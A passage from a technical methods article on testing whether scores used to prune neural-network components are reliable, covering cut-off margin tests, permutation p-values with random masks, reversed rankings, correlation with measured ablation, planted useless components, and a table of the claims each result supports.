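Even a reliable ranking can be uncertain at the point where pruning stops. Let $s_{(m)}$ be the highest score among the removed components, $s_{(m+1)}$ the lowest among those kept, and $\sigma_{(m)}$ and $\sigma_{(m+1)}$ their standard errors. The margin is

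$$z = \frac{s_{(m+1)} - s_{(m)}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{(m)}^2 + \sigma_{(m+1)}^2}}$$

If the score is an average over examples, the standard errors can be computed from the same run. The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. When all components are scored on the same examples, it is better to compute the difference for each example and take the standard error of those differences. *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (Oh, 2026), a method for choosing input variables, similarly evaluates all candidates with the same random seed so that different random draws can't cause differences between them.

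The usual one-sided 5% significance threshold, $z = 1.64$, is too low here because the same scores determine which two components to compare. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, correct for this selection. Their procedure compares every variable in the top $K$ with every variable outside it, and accepts the set only if all the comparisons are significant. For two neighbours with equal standard errors $\sigma$, this raises the threshold to 1.96, so their scores must differ by about $2.8\,\sigma$.

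In the 144-head example, that would be 0.14 points. Neighbouring scores near the cut-off differ by about 0.001 points in the flat case and 0.002 in the uneven one, so both rankings fail, even though the uneven one avoids most of the loss. With this many components, the scores on either side of the cut-off are nearly always close. Failing this test means only that one can't say exactly which components belong in the removed set.

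Passing is more informative. In the example with nine critical heads, a cut-off between those nine and the rest would leave a gap of more than a point. Several cut-offs are worth trying, since the one that passes may not be the one the compression target requires.

Goldwasser and Hooker's guarantee assumes unbiased scores. Qian and colleagues calculate how bias would change the margin. If each average score can be off by up to $L$, the gap between two averages can be off by up to $2L$. Because the errors are unknown, a cautious rule has to require a measured gap of more than $2L$ before it removes anything. The true gap must therefore exceed $4L$ plus an allowance for noise, and rescoring can't reduce the $4L$.

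Since $L$ is usually unknown, they set the margin from experience. They record how far valid candidates fall behind the leader on practice problems, then drop only candidates that fall further behind. An equivalent rule for a network could set the margin by measuring the damage from removing each of a sample of components. It would remove a variable number of components, possibly none.

### 4. Random controls with enough draws

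The next step is to prune with the ranking, with many plain random masks and with many matched ones. The plain masks test the ranking as a whole, and the matched ones test the choice within layers, as in the shuffle test. If $b$ of $M$ random masks do at least as well as the ranking, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{M+1}$$

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why 1 is added to both counts in $(b+1)/(M+1)$. If the ranking were no better than chance, it would be equally likely to land in any of the $M+1$ places among the random masks. Its chance of beating all of 100 masks would therefore be 1/101, so 100 draws cannot justify a p-value below 0.0099. The common shortcut $b/M$ would give zero when the ranking beats every mask.

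The difference becomes serious when there are many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, 1,000 random draws for each of 30,000 genes would produce about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and those would remain significant after every correction for multiple testing. The 75 circuits that each beat 100 random edge sets are a milder case. Together they are strong evidence, but Bayat Makou and colleagues would have needed 1,499 draws per circuit to call each one significant at the 5% level after dividing that level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction).

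With retraining, even 100 draws may take too much compute. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19. Three draws, which are common in the literature, are too few for that, and they give the standard deviation of random pruning only to within about half its value. A sensible compromise is to evaluate the full set of draws before retraining and a small number after it.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows what a larger number of draws can reveal. It studies a model that classifies sprays of particles from a collider, and claims that six of the model's 16 attention heads form a circuit. Keeping only those six heads gave an AUC of 0.953, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Random sets of six averaged 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.125. The circuit is only 0.7 standard deviations above that average, but the distribution is lopsided, and only 8 of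 200 random sets did as well, which gives a p-value of 0.045. It also suggests that about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would do as well, so the result can't show that these six heads are the mechanism. The paper says that the circuit is better than typical sets but not unique.

A statistically significant gain may not be useful, and a tie may only mean that the test set is too small to show a difference. It helps to decide before the test how large a difference would matter.

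### 5. The reversed ranking

Removing the highest-ranked components first requires only one more pruned network, so it is worth running alongside the random masks. In the additive model, the gap between pruning the lowest-ranked first and the highest-ranked first is twice the ranking's gain over random pruning. That gap is 0.18 points in the flat case and 6.20 in the uneven one. If exactly one of the two pruned networks is right on 10% of questions, detecting the larger gap at two standard errors would take about 100 questions, and detecting the smaller one would take about 125,000.

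One can check whether a few critical components produce the whole gap by keeping the top group in both networks and reversing only the order of the rest. In the example with nine critical heads, the gap would then disappear.

### 6. Correlation with measured ablation

A ranking can beat random pruning and still order most components wrongly, so testing a claim about particular components requires directly measuring the damage from removing them. The usual statistic is Spearman's correlation between score and ablation effect, calculated within each layer. Measuring the effects takes one run over the data per component, but a random sample of components is enough. The standard error is about 0.10 with 100 components and 0.19 with 30. The ablations should use different data from the scores, because noise shared by both can look like agreement.

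Noise in either measurement lowers the correlation. If $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the two reliabilities, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y}$$

It is safest to use this formula as *The Illusion of Robustness* does, to calculate what correlation we would observe for a given true correlation. If the ablations are as noisy as the scores, a perfectly valid score would have an observed correlation of 0.72 in the uneven case. In the flat case it would be only 0.04, so the test couldn't distinguish a perfect score from a worthless one.

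Dividing by the square root to recover the true correlation is riskier, because an estimated reliability just above zero makes the result enormous. *Measured or Real?* (2026) proves that the mean squared error of this correction is infinite, even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate random seeds. The paper describes this as a problem of small samples and low reliability. The flat case has this problem, since its estimated reliability would be negative about a third of the time, leaving the correction undefined.

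Ablating one component at a time misses interactions, such as those of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, so a claim about a group of components requires ablating the whole group at once and measuring the effect. The claim should also specify the type of ablation, because the type can change the ranking.

### 7. A planted component

The last test adds something useless to the network and checks where it ranks. Methods for choosing input variables have long done this. Oh describes one of them, Boruta, which makes a randomly shuffled "shadow" copy of each variable and keeps only the variables that score higher than the shadows. *SCOP* (2020) adapted the idea to filters. It feeds the network artificial images that contain no information about the labels, and makes each filter's responses to them compete with its responses to real images. Filters whose responses to the real images don't win are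 candidates for removal.

A simple version for heads or neurons is to add a few random ones per layer, with weights of typical size, and multiply their outputs by zero. They can't affect the network, so a valid score should put them last. A weight norm would place them in the middle. Taylor scores and ablation pass automatically here, because an output of zero gives them nothing to measure. A harder test for those is to split a neuron into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. The network computes exactly what it did before, and any score that adds up contributions should give each copy half the original value. (Both constructions are suggestions, not published tests.)

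Planting useless components is an easy way to test a ranking, but passing is weak evidence that the ranking is good. Suppose the 144 heads include a few planted ones whose removal has no true effect, measured with the usual noise. About 91% of the planted heads would score in the lowest quarter in the flat case, against 77% in the uneven case. The flat ranking does better because removing any one of its real heads lowers performance by about 0.10 points, so hardly any of them look useless. The test therefore shows whether a score can recognise useless components, but not whether it can order useful ones.

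### What each result permits

The table lists common combinations of results and the strongest claim that each one supports.

| Result | Permitted claim | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Two scorings agree no better than chance | None about the order | Use more data or a less noisy score |
| Scorings agree on one kind of data only | A ranking for that kind of data | Score on the data that matter |
| Scores are reliable, but the ranking ties with matched random masks and measured damage varies | The score has low validity | Try another score |
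| The ranking ties with matched random masks, and measured damage is reliably even | The components matter about equally, one at a time | Choose by convenience |
| Ranking beats plain random masks but not matched ones | The layer shares are useful | Choose at random within layers |
| Ranking beats matched masks, but reversing the order outside the top group makes no difference | The score finds the critical components | Make no claim about the rest |
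| Ranking beats matched masks only after retraining | The score may predict recovery | Don't use it to locate a function |
| Ranking beats matched masks and correlates with measured damage within layers | The order is informative for this data, ablation and share removed | Test the group if the claim is about a group |
| All pruned networks perform near chance | None | Remove fewer components |

The claims in the table assume that the tests could have detected a difference large enough to matter. An engineer compressing a model may need only the fifth row, but for interpretability, only the sixth and eighth rows support a claim about particular components.

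### When the scores are flat

If the components matter about equally, random pruning is a good method, and its results should be reported as an average and spread over several draws. Searching for a lucky mask isn't worthwhile, because random masks in the flat case differ by a standard deviation of only 0.05 points, and even the best of 100 would beat the average by only about 0.13 points. It makes more sense to remove the components whose removal speeds up the network most on the available hardware.

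Scores that are flat within layers can still differ between layers. One can then use the layer averages, which are less noisy than individual scores, to decide how much to remove from each layer, and choose the components within it at random. This allocation needs its own comparison with removing an equal share from every layer, since the averages may differ only because of the layers' width or scale.

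The remaining option is to score larger groups, such as all the heads in a layer. Whether this helps depends on how similar the heads within each group are. If the damage from removing a head varies independently from head to head, adding up 12 heads lowers the CV from 0.10 to 0.03. If all the heads in a layer do the same damage when removed, the CV stays at 0.10, but the differences between groups become 12 times larger in points and are easier to distinguish from noise. Using scores to choose three of 12 layers and removing all their heads would then avoid about 0.42 points of damage in the flat case, compared with 0.09 for single heads and 0.46 for a perfect ranking. These figures assume that the damage still adds up when a whole layer loses its heads, which may not be true. Removing all the heads from BERT's middle layers did more damage than removing the same number at random, so any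 grouping needs a random control made of groups of the same size.
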